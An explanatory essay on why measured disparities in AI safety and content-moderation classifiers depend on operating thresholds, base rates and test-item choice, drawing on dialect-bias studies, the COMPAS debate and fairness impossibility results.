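# Why safety classifier disparity findings depend on operating thresholds and base rates

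## How a safety classifier's score becomes a decision, and how disparities are measured

A safety classifier is a model that scores text for harm so that a system can block it, refuse it, or send it to a human reviewer. Social networks run these models on posts, and AI companies run them on prompts to chatbots and image generators. Since the late 2010s, researchers have reported that classifiers flag harmless text more often when it is written in some dialects, mentions some groups of people, or covers some topics.

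In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested filters that screen prompts for image generators. They took 2,400 harmless prompts in Standard American English, had a language model rewrite each one in five other dialects of English, and ran every version through NSFW-T, an open-source filter with a cut-off of 0.5. NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6% of the standard prompts, 32.4% of the African American English versions and 43.8% of the Chicano English ones. The rate for Indian English was about the same as for the standard prompts, at 15.7%, and the rate for Jamaican English was lower, at 8.0%.

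The percentages alone aren't enough to tell whether the filter holds speakers of two of these dialects to a harsher standard. They are error rates at one cut-off on one set of prompts, and a different cut-off or set would have produced different percentages, perhaps with a much smaller gap. To judge them, a reader has to know how the filter decides whether to flag a text.

### From text to flag

One prompt asks for a black-and-white photograph of an unmade bed with an open laptop on rumpled sheets. NSFW-T gives the standard version a score of 0.07 and the African American English version 0.69. The African American English version has the laptop "sittin'" on the sheets and light coming through "da window".

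The filter turns these scores into decisions by flagging any item that scores at or above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the first prompt passes and the second is flagged. At 0.7 both pass, and at 0.05 both are flagged. The scores differ by 0.62 in every case, but the filter treats the two prompts differently only at some thresholds.

Commercial moderation services mostly work this way and leave the last step to the customer. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) describes how the customer submits a text, receives scores for categories of harm, and then chooses both the threshold and the consequence, which may be deletion, an age barrier, a warning label or human review. OpenAI's service returns a yes-or-no flag along with a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, and its *Moderation* guide tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own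 policy.

Google sorts its scores into four levels (negligible, low, medium, high) and lets the developer choose how many of them to block. A sample in Google's *Safety and content filters* shows a model's reply with a harassment score of 0.72, which counts as medium. The filter blocks the reply because the developer picked the strictest setting. The most lenient setting that still blocks anything would have let the same reply through. For recent Gemini models, the adjustable filters are off unless the developer turns them on. Google advises testing to find the right level on its *Safety settings* page.

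Operators often use a default threshold without knowingly choosing it. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, in a version from early 2025, describes a default that blocks content of medium severity and above. According to API7's *OpenAI Moderation Guardrails*, the company's gateway software uses OpenAI's own flag unless the customer sets other thresholds. An older plugin for news-site comments from The Coral Project rejected any comment that scored above 0.8 for toxicity unless the site changed the threshold. A newspaper that installed the plugin therefore had a threshold from the first day, quite possibly without any editor knowing what it was.

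The vendor's own cut-off can also be unclear. In a forum thread, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer reports that OpenAI's service flagged an image for violence at a score of 0.35. In an example in OpenAI's guide, an image scores 0.38 for graphic violence but is not flagged in that category. The built-in cut-offs therefore seem to differ by category, and the guide does not list them. OpenAI also warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration because it keeps upgrading the underlying model. The same threshold may therefore flag different content over time.

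### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 comments, human reviewers judge 100 harmful and 900 harmless, and a classifier flags 170 at some threshold. Each comment then falls into one of four cells, depending on how reviewers judged it and whether the classifier flagged it.

| | Harmful (100) | Harmless (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (170) | 80: harm caught (true positives) | 90: harmless speech blocked (false positives) |
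| Not flagged (830) | 20: harm missed (false negatives) | 810: harmless speech let through (true negatives) |

The base rate is the share of comments that are harmful, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. It does not depend on the classifier. The true positive rate is the share of harmful comments that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are harmful, here 80 of 170, or 47%. Economists call precision the hit rate.

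People easily mix up the false positive rate and precision, and the two can leave opposite impressions of the same classifier. Using the table above, a vendor could truthfully report that its classifier lets 90% of harmless comments through, and a critic could reply that more than half of the comments it blocked were harmless. Both are correct because harmless comments outnumber harmful ones nine to one, so even a modest false positive rate produces many wrong flags.

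A classifier is calibrated if, at every score, the score matches the share of comments that are harmful. For example, if it gives 50 comments a score of 0.6, 30 of them should be harmful. It is calibrated across groups if this also holds within each group. Calibration is not guaranteed, and the moderation company Unitary tells customers in *How to select thresholds* that its scores are uncalibrated and that they should pick thresholds using their own data.

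Suppose that lowering the threshold on the same 1,000 comments makes the classifier catch 90 of the harmful ones instead of 80, but also wrongly flag 180 of the harmless ones instead of 90. Precision then drops to 33%. Raising the threshold again reverses both changes. Each threshold gives a true positive rate and a false positive rate, which together are called an operating point. Here the operating points are 80% and 10% at the higher threshold, and 90% and 20% at the lower one. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from radar engineering). The area under the curve, usually written AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

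A better classifier offers better trade-offs between missed harmful content and wrongly flagged harmless content, but someone still has to choose a threshold. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that, for hate speech in tweets, no threshold achieved both high precision and a high true positive rate in any of the languages studied. Fully automatic moderation would have either blocked a lot of harmless speech or missed much of the hate speech. The scores were still useful for prioritizing human review, since about half of the hateful tweets were in the highest-scoring 3.2% of content.

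Vendor documentation seldom shows the operating point. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives one number per category, which averages precision over the whole range of thresholds (0.790 for hate, for instance). OpenAI acknowledges in it that the moderation model may be biased towards certain demographic attributes, but the document has no thresholds and no error rates by group, so a customer can't use it to work out how often a given threshold would block harmless posts in a given dialect.

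### Why both errors matter

A comparison that covers only wrongly blocked speech can miss a disparity. Kim and colleagues ran the same prompts, and a matching set of harmful ones, through OpenAI's moderation service. On Standard American English, it wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless prompts, compared with 15.6% for NSFW-T, but it also caught only 30.0% of harmful ones, compared with 71.6% for NSFW-T. So few false positives left little room for a dialect gap in wrongly flagged prompts, and the researchers found no notable one. But the service caught fewer of the harmful prompts in African American English (26.9%) and Jamaican English (25.4%) than in Standard American English.

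Languages give a starker example. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems on hateful statements and harmless look-alikes in eleven languages. One of them, the eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, wrongly flagged 19.9% of the harmless look-alikes in Hindi written in Latin letters, the lowest figure for any language and well below the 26.2% for English. On that measure Hindi speakers got the best treatment of anyone. But the model missed 77.1% of the implicit hate in Hindi, meaning hateful statements without slurs or open insults, and only 8.6% in English. It flagged little of either kind because it read the language badly. (The authors run or advise a company that sells moderation technology, though they tested none of its products.)

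The two errors also harm different people. Wrongly flagging a post silences its writer, while missing an abusive post leaves its target exposed, and the target of abuse in a dialect or language is often another speaker of it. Sabadin and colleagues therefore object to making a classifier less sensitive to one dialect so that it blocks fewer harmless posts, because doing so also reduces the protection that dialect's speakers get.

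### Whose words, about whom, on what subject

So far, "group" has meant a dialect or a language. Studies of unequal flagging also use the word for at least two other things, and headlines tend to conflate them.

Researchers compare results by dialect or language to test whether the form of a text changes how a classifier treats it. The dialect or language label describes the text, and only indirectly a person. For example, a language model wrote every dialect prompt that Kim and colleagues used, and they don't claim that the prompts represent how any community speaks.

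Disparities can also be measured by the group a statement mentions, whoever wrote it. This means checking, for example, whether a statement about women gets the same treatment as one about Muslims. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) had four current language models label hate speech in HateCheck, a public test suite of short written statements. They focused on 421 sentence templates that are identical across seven groups except for the group's name. Two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about the other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The models' written explanations suggest this happened because they tended to read hostility towards "women like you" as personal dislike, but the same words about trans people as an attack on a group.

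Topic can also produce disparities. In a study of sexism in Arabic posts, *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) warns that a model such as GPT-5.6 Terra could wrongly flag religious discussion of modesty and neutral debate about gender roles. This can happen even when dialect and the identity of the people discussed play no part. Hartmann and colleagues describe a similar result from an audit before 2025, in which OpenAI's filter flagged plot summaries of television shows more often in some genres than in others.

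One post can belong to all three kinds of group. For example, a Black writer who uses a reclaimed slur (a slur that members of the targeted group use among themselves) may be writing in African American English, about Black people, on the topic of racism. If a classifier flags the post, the flag will count as a dialect error in a study of dialects and as an identity error in a study of identities, even though the slur alone may have caused it.

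### Two readings of a gap

Suppose a careful study finds that a classifier wrongly flags twice as many harmless posts from one group as from another. One explanation is a double standard, in which the system flags the first group's posts at a lower true probability of harm. This can happen without anyone intending it or setting two thresholds. If a dialect raises scores without making the content more harmful, a single threshold is effectively stricter for posts in that dialect. The photograph of the unmade bed looks very much like an example of such a double standard.

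The other explanation is that the gap is a statistical by-product. Suppose a classifier treats all posts with the same chance of harm alike, but one group's harmless posts include more borderline ones, such as quoted insults, angry replies to racists, and jokes between friends that a stranger would take for threats. More of that group's harmless posts will score above the threshold, so its false positive rate will be higher even though the threshold is the same for everyone. Economists call this infra-marginality, because the false positive rate averages over all of a group's harmless posts, including those far from the margin where the decision changes.

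There is evidence that test sets can create gaps of this sort. Hartmann and colleagues caution that if one group in a dataset has many more edge cases than the others, its error rates will rise and an auditor can no longer infer bias from them. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) argues that raw refusal rates are misleading for chat models, which refuse requests without showing a score, because demographic groups appear with different frequency in the toxic and benign parts of benchmarks. In HateCheck, 132 of the 553 templates that name a group exist only for some groups, and 81 of those 132 are built around reclaimed slurs. When Wang and Song restricted the comparison to identical sentences, most of the apparent disparity in false positives disappeared, but the disparity in missed hate against women remained.

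Even when a disparity is a by-product, people who use reclaimed slurs harmlessly still lose their posts, whatever the statistics show about the classifier's bar. A platform may well decide that this is reason enough to act. Seeing the disparity as a by-product changes the diagnosis and therefore the likely fix.

The dialect result for NSFW-T is harder to explain away as a by-product than most, because each prompt has a counterpart with the same content, so the mix of topics can't differ between dialects. But no native speaker checked the rewritten prompts, so the rewriting itself may have contributed to the gap. The researchers report the gap at a threshold of 0.5, and it could be larger or smaller at another.

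## Why one threshold gives groups different error rates

A classifier can have different false positive rates for two groups even when it treats them exactly alike. In a hypothetical example, a platform receives 1,000 messages from each of two groups, A and B, who write in different dialects. Its classifier gives each message one of four scores. The scores are calibrated in both groups, so a message's score is its true risk of being harmful. The platform flags every message from either group that scores 0.5 or higher.

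| Score (true risk) | Group A: messages | A: harmful | A: harmless | Group B: messages | B: harmful | B: harmless | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 900 | 45 | 855 | 700 | 35 | 665 | No |
| 0.3 | 60 | 18 | 42 | 150 | 45 | 105 | No |
| 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 12 | 100 | 60 | 40 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 50 | 45 | 5 | Yes |
| Total | 1,000 | 90 | 910 | 1,000 | 185 | 815 | |

The groups differ only in their risk distributions, meaning how many messages each has at each level of risk. Group B has more borderline messages and more clearly harmful ones. This could be because its writers argue about politics more often or because trolls have joined its forums, but the reason doesn't affect the arithmetic.

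| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 90 of 1,000 = 9% | 185 of 1,000 = 18.5% |
| False positive rate | 13 of 910 = 1.4% | 45 of 815 = 5.5% |
| True positive rate | 27 of 90 = 30% | 105 of 185 = 57% |
| Precision | 27 of 40 = 67.5% | 105 of 150 = 70% |

An auditor could truthfully report that the platform wrongly flags harmless messages from group B almost four times as often as harmless messages from group A. That gap doesn't prove a double standard, though many readers would think it does, because the platform makes the same decision about messages with the same risk, whichever group they come from. The gap is also reversed for harmful messages, since the classifier misses 70% of group A's and 43% of group B's.

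### An average over messages far from the threshold

The groups' false positive rates differ because each rate is an average over all of a group's harmless messages, most of which are far below the threshold. In group A, 94% of the harmless messages have a risk of 0.05, compared with 82% in group B. A threshold of 0.5 doesn't flag these messages, but they all count in the denominator, which lowers the rate. Group A has more of them, and it has fewer harmless messages that look dangerous (13 compared with 45).

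This is an example of infra-marginality. A double standard, such as flagging group B's messages at a score of 0.6 but not group A's, would affect messages close to the threshold. The false positive rate is calculated over all of a group's benign messages, including those far from the threshold.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, give a hypothetical case in which this mixing hides an injustice. Prosecutors start enforcing low-level drug laws mainly against Black residents. The new defendants pose little risk of violence, so judges release them before trial. The policy hurts the community, but it lowers the false positive rate for Black defendants because the number of harmless defendants grows while the number of harmless people in jail stays the same.

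The same thing would happen in group B if its writers sent 2,500 more everyday messages with a risk of 0.05. The false positive rate would drop from 5.5% to 1.4%, level with group A's, and the platform would block the same 45 harmless messages.

The effect also appears in medical data, where there is no suspicion of prejudice. In a later revision of the same work, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) estimated diabetes risk for about 15,000 US adults and applied a proposed rule of screening anyone with a risk of at least 1.5%. About 11% of Asian Americans in the data had diabetes, compared with 9% of white Americans. Among people without the disease, the rule would send 79% of Asian Americans and 67% of white Americans for a test. To screen equal shares of both groups, doctors would have to use a threshold of 2.2% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. As Corbett-Davies and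 colleagues point out, some Asian Americans at relatively high risk would then go untested, while some white Americans at low risk would be tested unnecessarily.

A low false positive rate can even result from a bad classifier. Suppose the platform's classifier could not process group B's dialect at all and gave every message in it the group's average risk, 0.185. The scores would still be calibrated, but no message would reach 0.5, so the false positive and true positive rates would both be zero. Corbett-Davies and Goel ran a similar experiment on data about criminal defendants in Florida. They made the risk estimates for Black defendants progressively less informative until the false positive rate matched the one for white defendants. By then the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

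### COMPAS and the arithmetic of base rates

The Florida data come from the dispute that made these statistics famous, which concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk but only 23.5% of white defendants. ProPublica called the tool biased. The developer, Northpointe, answered that the tool's precision, the probability that a high-risk rating was right, was about equal for both races.

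Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the two findings fit together, using an identity that holds for any classifier at any threshold where it catches something:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

Here FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates, and p is the base rate. The identity follows from counting flags among N messages. The classifier correctly flags TPR × p × N of them, and for each correct flag, it makes (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones on average. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p) × N harmless messages gives the FPR.

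For group B, p/(1 − p) is 0.185/0.815, or 0.227. At 70% precision, the second term is 0.3/0.7, or 0.429. The true positive rate is 0.568. The product of these three values is 0.055, which matches the 5.5% in the table.

The identity also shows why the groups' false positive rates differ. The base rate term is 2.3 times as large for group B as for group A, and the true positive rate is 1.9 times as large. Group B's slightly better precision reduces their combined effect a little, so its false positive rate is 3.9 times as high as group A's.

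If two groups have different base rates and a classifier has the same precision in both, its false positive rate and true positive rate can't both be equal across the groups. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested, so at least one of these rates had to differ at any threshold where precision was equal. Chouldechova calculated that removing the false positive gap while keeping precision equal would have required COMPAS to miss around 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested, compared with the 28% it missed in ProPublica's analysis.

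Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, with no threshold involved. They set three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated within each group.
- Harmless items have the same average score in both groups.
- Harmful items have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. They also showed that the conditions can hold approximately only when one of those two exceptions approximately holds.

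When base rates differ, a calibrated classifier can't give harmless messages the same average score in both groups, and also do so for harmful messages, unless it is perfect. In the example, calibration means that each group's scores add up to its number of harmful messages, which is 90 for group A and 185 for group B. Let x be the average score of harmless messages and y the average score of harmful ones, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. Then 910x + 90y = 90, and 815x + 185y = 185. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every harmless message scores 0 and every harmful one scores 1. Real classifiers don't separate messages perfectly, so at least one of the averages must differ between the groups. In the example both do, with harmless messages averaging 0.07 in group A and 0.11 in group B, and harmful ones averaging 0.30 and 0.50.

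With calibrated scores and one threshold, the group with the higher base rate doesn't always have the higher false positive rate. Suppose a third group has 800 messages at a risk of 0.05 and 200 at 0.9. Its base rate is 22%, higher than group B's, but its false positive rate is only 2.6%, because most of its harmful messages are easy to recognize and none of its messages have intermediate risk.

*Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (Camp, 2025) gives a condition under which the stronger conclusion holds. The ratio of one group's share of items at each score to the other group's share must keep rising with the score. The group with the higher base rate then has higher false positive and true positive rates at every threshold, except at extremes where the classifier flags everything or nothing, and its precision is at least as high. Groups A and B meet the condition because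 the ratio of B's messages to A's rises from 0.8 to 2.5, 3.3 and 5. Camp found that the COMPAS scores meet it too. An auditor can check the condition from the scores alone, but Camp warns against using the result as an excuse not to look for harm.

### The case for a single threshold

None of this settles where the threshold should be, or whether it should be the same for everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel approach both questions through the costs and benefits of each decision. Applied to moderation, their method begins with a message whose probability of being harmful is r, and with four values:

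- L, the benefit of leaving a harmless message up
- W, the cost of wrongly flagging a harmless message
- C, the benefit of catching a harmful message
- M, the cost of missing a harmful message

Leaving the message up has an expected value of L(1 − r) − Mr. Flagging it has an expected value of Cr − W(1 − r). Flagging is at least as good when

r ≥ (L + W) / (L + W + C + M)

The right-hand side is the threshold. If L and C are zero, so that only mistakes matter, it reduces to W/(W + M). A platform that considers a wrongful block and a missed threat equally bad should therefore flag at 0.5, as in the example. If it considers a missed threat worse, it should use a lower threshold.

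The 2023 revision derives the same rule with fewer symbols by counting only the net gain from acting in each case. For diabetes, the threshold is the cost of a test divided by the benefit of early treatment. If the benefit is 50 times the cost, doctors should screen everyone with a risk of at least 2%.

The formula includes neither the base rate nor the group. If the four values are the same for everyone, so is the best threshold, and any other policy flags some messages while letting through others that are more likely to be harmful. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that for almost every set of group risk distributions, the best policy produces unequal false positive rates. They conclude that a gap in error rates reflects the shapes of the distributions more than the quality of the decisions.

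Chouldechova is more open to using different thresholds. She suggests that it may sometimes be better to accept unequal precision in exchange for equal error rates, by setting a separate threshold for each group. In the example, the platform could bring group B's false positive rate down to 1.4% by still flagging B's messages at 0.9 but letting through 83 of the 100 at 0.6. Group B's true positive rate would then fall to about 30%, so both error rates would match group A's.

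The change would spare 33 harmless messages and let through 50 harmful ones. The platform would still flag all 30 of group A's messages scored 0.6, so messages equally likely to be harmful would be treated differently depending on the writer's dialect, which is a double standard against group A. The platform could instead leave group B's flags unchanged and flag more of group A's messages. It would then have to flag 53 of A's 60 messages scored 0.3, blocking 37 harmless messages to catch 16 harmful ones.

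If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, both changes do more harm than good. The argument for a single threshold is strong when its assumptions hold and weaker when they fail, as they often do in content moderation.

### What the argument takes for granted

A single threshold applies the same standard to every group only if the scores reflect true risk, and NSFW-T's scores for the two versions of the unmade-bed prompt suggest that they sometimes don't. In a milder case from the diabetes data, Corbett-Davies and colleagues left race out of the risk model, and a nominal threshold of 1.5% then corresponded to an actual risk of about 1% for white patients and 3% for Asian patients.

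The labels also have to be accurate. Suppose reviewers unfamiliar with group B's dialect mark 60 of its 100 messages that scored 0.6 as harmful, but 20 of those 60 are jokes between friends that the reviewers mistook for threats. The true risk of these 100 messages is 0.4, so they should all pass under a threshold of 0.5. The classifier learned from these reviewers' labels, and the auditor checks it against labels from the same reviewers, so the scores look perfectly calibrated. The example's tables would stay the same even though the platform would be holding group B to a harsher standard.

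Corbett-Davies and Goel call this kind of error perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. It also affects the COMPAS data, which record who was rearrested, not who committed another crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people labeled harmless may have reoffended without being caught. If police catch offenders from one group more often, comparisons of error rates may mislead. Unlike a court, a moderation team can check its labels by asking speakers of the dialect to reread the messages.

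The argument also assumes that mistakes do equal harm in both groups. Suppose group B's writers have few other places to talk to one another, so a wrongful block harms them twice as much as it harms group A's writers. The formula W/(W + M) then gives a threshold of 0.67 for group B and 0.5 for group A, and group B's messages at 0.6 should pass. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this reason for different thresholds, but it does not lead to equal error rates. Group B's false positive rate would drop to 0.6%, less than half of group A's.

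Harms and benefits may also fall on different people. In the diabetes case, the patient who undergoes the test also gains from early treatment, so the best threshold overall is also best for each patient. In moderation, a wrongful block harms the writer, while catching abuse benefits its target. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that harms and benefits often stay within one community, for instance because most victims of violent crime know the offender. That may hold for abuse among speakers of the same dialect, but when the targets are outsiders, the threshold that is best overall may leave group B worse off. The platform has to decide how to weigh the two groups' interests, because the formula doesn't determine those weights.

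### Is an unequal false positive rate unfair in itself?

Even if the scores and labels are accurate and the costs are equal, group B's false positive rate is almost four times as high as group A's. The philosopher Robert Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that this difference is not unfair.

His main example is a teacher who grades papers from two sections of a course. Every paper deserves either an A or a B. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, and in Section 2 the numbers are reversed. In both sections, 20% of the Bs the teacher gives are wrong, which is 2 of 10 in Section 1 and 4 of 20 in Section 2. But the students who deserved an A wrongly got a B at different rates, 10% (2 of 20) in Section 1 and 40% (4 of 10) in Section 2.

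A student in Section 2 who wrongly got a B complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as he would have been in Section 1. Long replies that the student has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the teacher would have read the same paper in the same way. Long argues that, in general, a higher false positive rate doesn't give the members of a group any reason to prefer belonging to another group, so they have no complaint of procedural unfairness based on that rate. If nobody has such a complaint, the inequality alone doesn't make the procedure unfair.

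Long adds that equalizing the rates can have perverse results. Suppose officials used COMPAS scores to give money to people at high risk of rearrest instead of jailing them. Equal false positive rates would then require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so some would be denied money that white defendants at the same risk received. Similarly, a platform that used flags to offer support to people in distress would have to make help harder to get for the group that needed it more.

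The argument works well for a person whose message is already written. A harmless message that scores 0.6 is flagged in either group, and one that scores 0.05 passes in either group, so its writer would gain nothing by switching. The argument works less well for a person who has not yet written anything, because someone who grew up in a different community would write different messages, whereas the student's paper would have been the same in either section. For example, if group B's members attract more abuse, they may spend more time quoting and replying to it, and harmless messages of that kind get higher risk scores. Belonging to group B then raises a harmless writer's chance of having a message flagged, even though the classifier applies the same rule to every message. That writer has a reason to wish their situation were different, although it is not clear that their complaint is against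 the classifier.

Harmless writers in group B also have more messages wrongly blocked, whatever the cause. Chouldechova shows that when a high-risk rating brings a fixed extra penalty, the difference in the average penalty between two groups' harmless members equals that penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the platform suspended an account for 24 hours with each flag, a harmless message would lead to an average suspension of 1.3 hours in group B and 0.3 hours in group A, even if the scores were calibrated.

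Long accepts much of this. He writes that a high false positive rate can damage a community, and that the damage may compound as the rate rises. A platform's users might tolerate an occasional wrongful block but leave once blocks become routine. Each wrongful block would then do more harm in a group that already suffers many of them, and by Long's reasoning the greater harm would justify a higher threshold for that group. He also thinks unequal rates are a reason to examine a system more closely, since they can be a sign of miscalibrated scores or an underlying inequality.

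The remaining disagreement is mostly about what a gap proves. A false positive rate of 5.5% is good evidence that wrongful blocks burden harmless writers in group B more, but poor evidence that the platform holds them to a harsher standard. The platform can reduce that burden while keeping the same thresholds for both groups, because it doesn't have to block every message it flags. If it sent messages scoring from 0.6 up to 0.9 to human reviewers and automatically blocked only those scoring 0.9 or higher, it would avoid up to 40 of the 45 wrongful blocks in group B and 12 of the 13 in group A. The actual number would depend on whether the reviewers understood group B's dialect.

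## How base rates and the choice of test items change a disparity

A group's base rate can affect a disparity in two ways. If the group has more harmful messages and its harmless ones stay the same, the classifier's precision for that group changes but its false positive rate doesn't. If the group also has more borderline messages, the false positive rate changes too.

Suppose group A from the example gets 60 more harmful messages. Trolls might send them with the same mix of abuse as before, so the new messages score like the old harmful ones. Or a heated election might produce 100 new messages that all score 0.6, of which 60 are harmful and 40 harmless.

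| | Group A before | With the trolls | With the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 9% | 14% | 14% |
| False positive rate | 13 of 910 = 1.4% | 13 of 910 = 1.4% | 53 of 950 = 5.6% |
| True positive rate | 27 of 90 = 30% | 45 of 150 = 30% | 87 of 150 = 58% |
| Precision | 27 of 40 = 67.5% | 45 of 58 = 78% | 87 of 140 = 62% |

The trolls add no harmless messages, so the false positive rate can't change, and precision rises because more of the flagged messages are harmful. The election almost quadruples the false positive rate and lowers precision. An auditor who knew only that the base rate had risen from 9% to 14% couldn't have predicted either result.

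### Precision when harm is rare

Harm is usually much rarer than in the example. At a base rate of 5%, a classifier with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% that screens 100,000 messages catches 4,500 of the 5,000 harmful ones and wrongly flags 950 of the 95,000 harmless ones, so its precision is 83%. At a base rate of 0.1%, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful messages and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so its precision is 8%. A harmless message has a 1% chance of being flagged in both cases.

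Chouldechova's identity, rearranged, gives the general rule:

precision/(1 − precision) = p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR

The last term is 90 for this classifier. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns tools that predict violent crime, uses the same arithmetic to show that at a base rate of 1%, the term must reach 99 for half the flags to be correct. At a base rate of 0.1%, it must reach 999, so a classifier that catches 90% of harmful messages would need a false positive rate of 0.09% or lower.

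A test on data with a high base rate can make a very poor detector look precise. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes a detector, unrelated to moderation, whose precision averaged 95.5% on two sets of items in which at least 82% were genuine cases. On a third set, where 10.5% were genuine, its precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% that the formula predicts. The detector's false positive rate was 36%, but the first two sets contained few or no negatives that it could wrongly flag.

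Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, found a similar drop for a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse. (A firm engaged by the service's vendor paid for the audit.) On English messages, half of them harmful, the detector for social engineering had a precision of 95.7%. With the same error rates and a base rate of 1%, its precision would be about 18%.

### How common harm is in real traffic

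Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, measured base rates directly. Three annotators read each of 240,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, with 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four countries. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The share was 1.7% in India and 0.2% in Kenya, though the Kenyan figure is based on only 31 hateful tweets.

The classifier above, which flags 90% of harmful tweets and 1% of harmless ones, would have a precision of 61% in India and 15% in Kenya. A harmless tweet would be equally likely to be flagged in either country, but a much larger share of the flagged tweets in Kenya would be harmless. Someone who compared only precision could easily conclude, wrongly, that the classifier was harsher on Kenyans.

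Estimates of the base rate for the same place can also differ. *NaijaHate* (2024) puts the share of hateful tweets in Nigeria at 0.16%, while Tonneau and colleagues put it at 0.3%. When harm is this rare, doubling the base rate nearly doubles precision.

Published base rates for chatbots are scarcer. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Better Respond to Mental Health Crises*, OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users talked to ChatGPT about suicide and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These are shares of users, not of requests, and a user who mentions suicide hasn't necessarily asked for anything harmful. OpenAI warns in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers a lot.

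Outsiders usually can't check what share of real requests are harmful, because they don't have access to private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether public conversations could stand in for OpenAI's private ones. They took about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, had recent models write new replies, and compared the rates of bad replies with those in OpenAI's own traffic. The public data predicted the private rates to within a factor of about three on average. But the study covers what models do wrong and doesn't report how many requests are harmful.

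Even if someone could estimate that share equally well, precision would remain very uncertain. If the estimate were 0.1% and the true share were between a third of that and three times that, the precision of the classifier above could be anywhere from 3% to 21%. None of these chatbot sources breaks its figures down by dialect or by the group a request mentions, so they can't show how precision differs between groups.

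### Balanced test sets

Many test sets contain about as many harmful items as harmless ones. This gives the auditor enough harmful items to measure the true positive rate, which a random sample of traffic often wouldn't. It also gives every group the same base rate in the test set, though this may not remove the effect of base rates from a comparison between groups.

Suppose an auditor balances the example by keeping all of each group's harmful messages and randomly drawing an equal number of its harmless ones. The false positive rates would still be about 1.4% for group A and 5.5% for group B, because group B's harmless messages include more borderline ones, and so would a random sample of them.

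Balancing the test set changes precision, so the result no longer describes the platform. Precision would be about 95% for group A and 91% for group B, compared with 67.5% and 70% in real traffic. The flags would look far more accurate than they are, and group A would appear to have higher precision than group B when the opposite is true.

An auditor can correct for this by measuring the two error rates on the balanced set and putting them into the formula with each group's real base rate. That works only if the test items resemble the platform's own harmful and harmless messages, and often they don't.

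### Test items written to be difficult

Test designers often write harmless items that look harmful. XSTest, a suite for measuring over-refusal (a language model's refusal of harmless requests), has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that contrast with them. In HateCheck, 68.8% of the statements are hateful. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) wrote each of its harmless statements by slightly changing a hateful one, such as by turning "I hate immigrants" into "I love immigrants".

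Items like these are good for finding weaknesses, but an error rate measured on them describes a population that the test designers created. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI cautions that it made its mental health tests deliberately challenging and that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

In Tuzhykov's audit, the false positive rate varied widely by type of item. The service wrongly flagged 5.8% of harmless messages made by minimally editing harmful ones, and 1.3% of ordinary messages on the same topics, such as genuine bank warnings. It flagged none of the 358 educational texts, accounts of past incidents and unrelated everyday messages. The overall false positive rate was 1.6%, but a different mix of the same items could have produced a rate anywhere from 0% to 5.8%.

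The audit also found an apparent language disparity. The service wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless messages in Ukrainian and 1.3% of those in English. All seven Ukrainian errors were on minimally edited messages, of which there were only 36. Without messages of this type, the Ukrainian rate would have been zero and the English rate about 1%. Tuzhykov couldn't tell whether the service is worse at classifying such messages in Ukrainian or the edits had left more of the harmful content in the Ukrainian messages.

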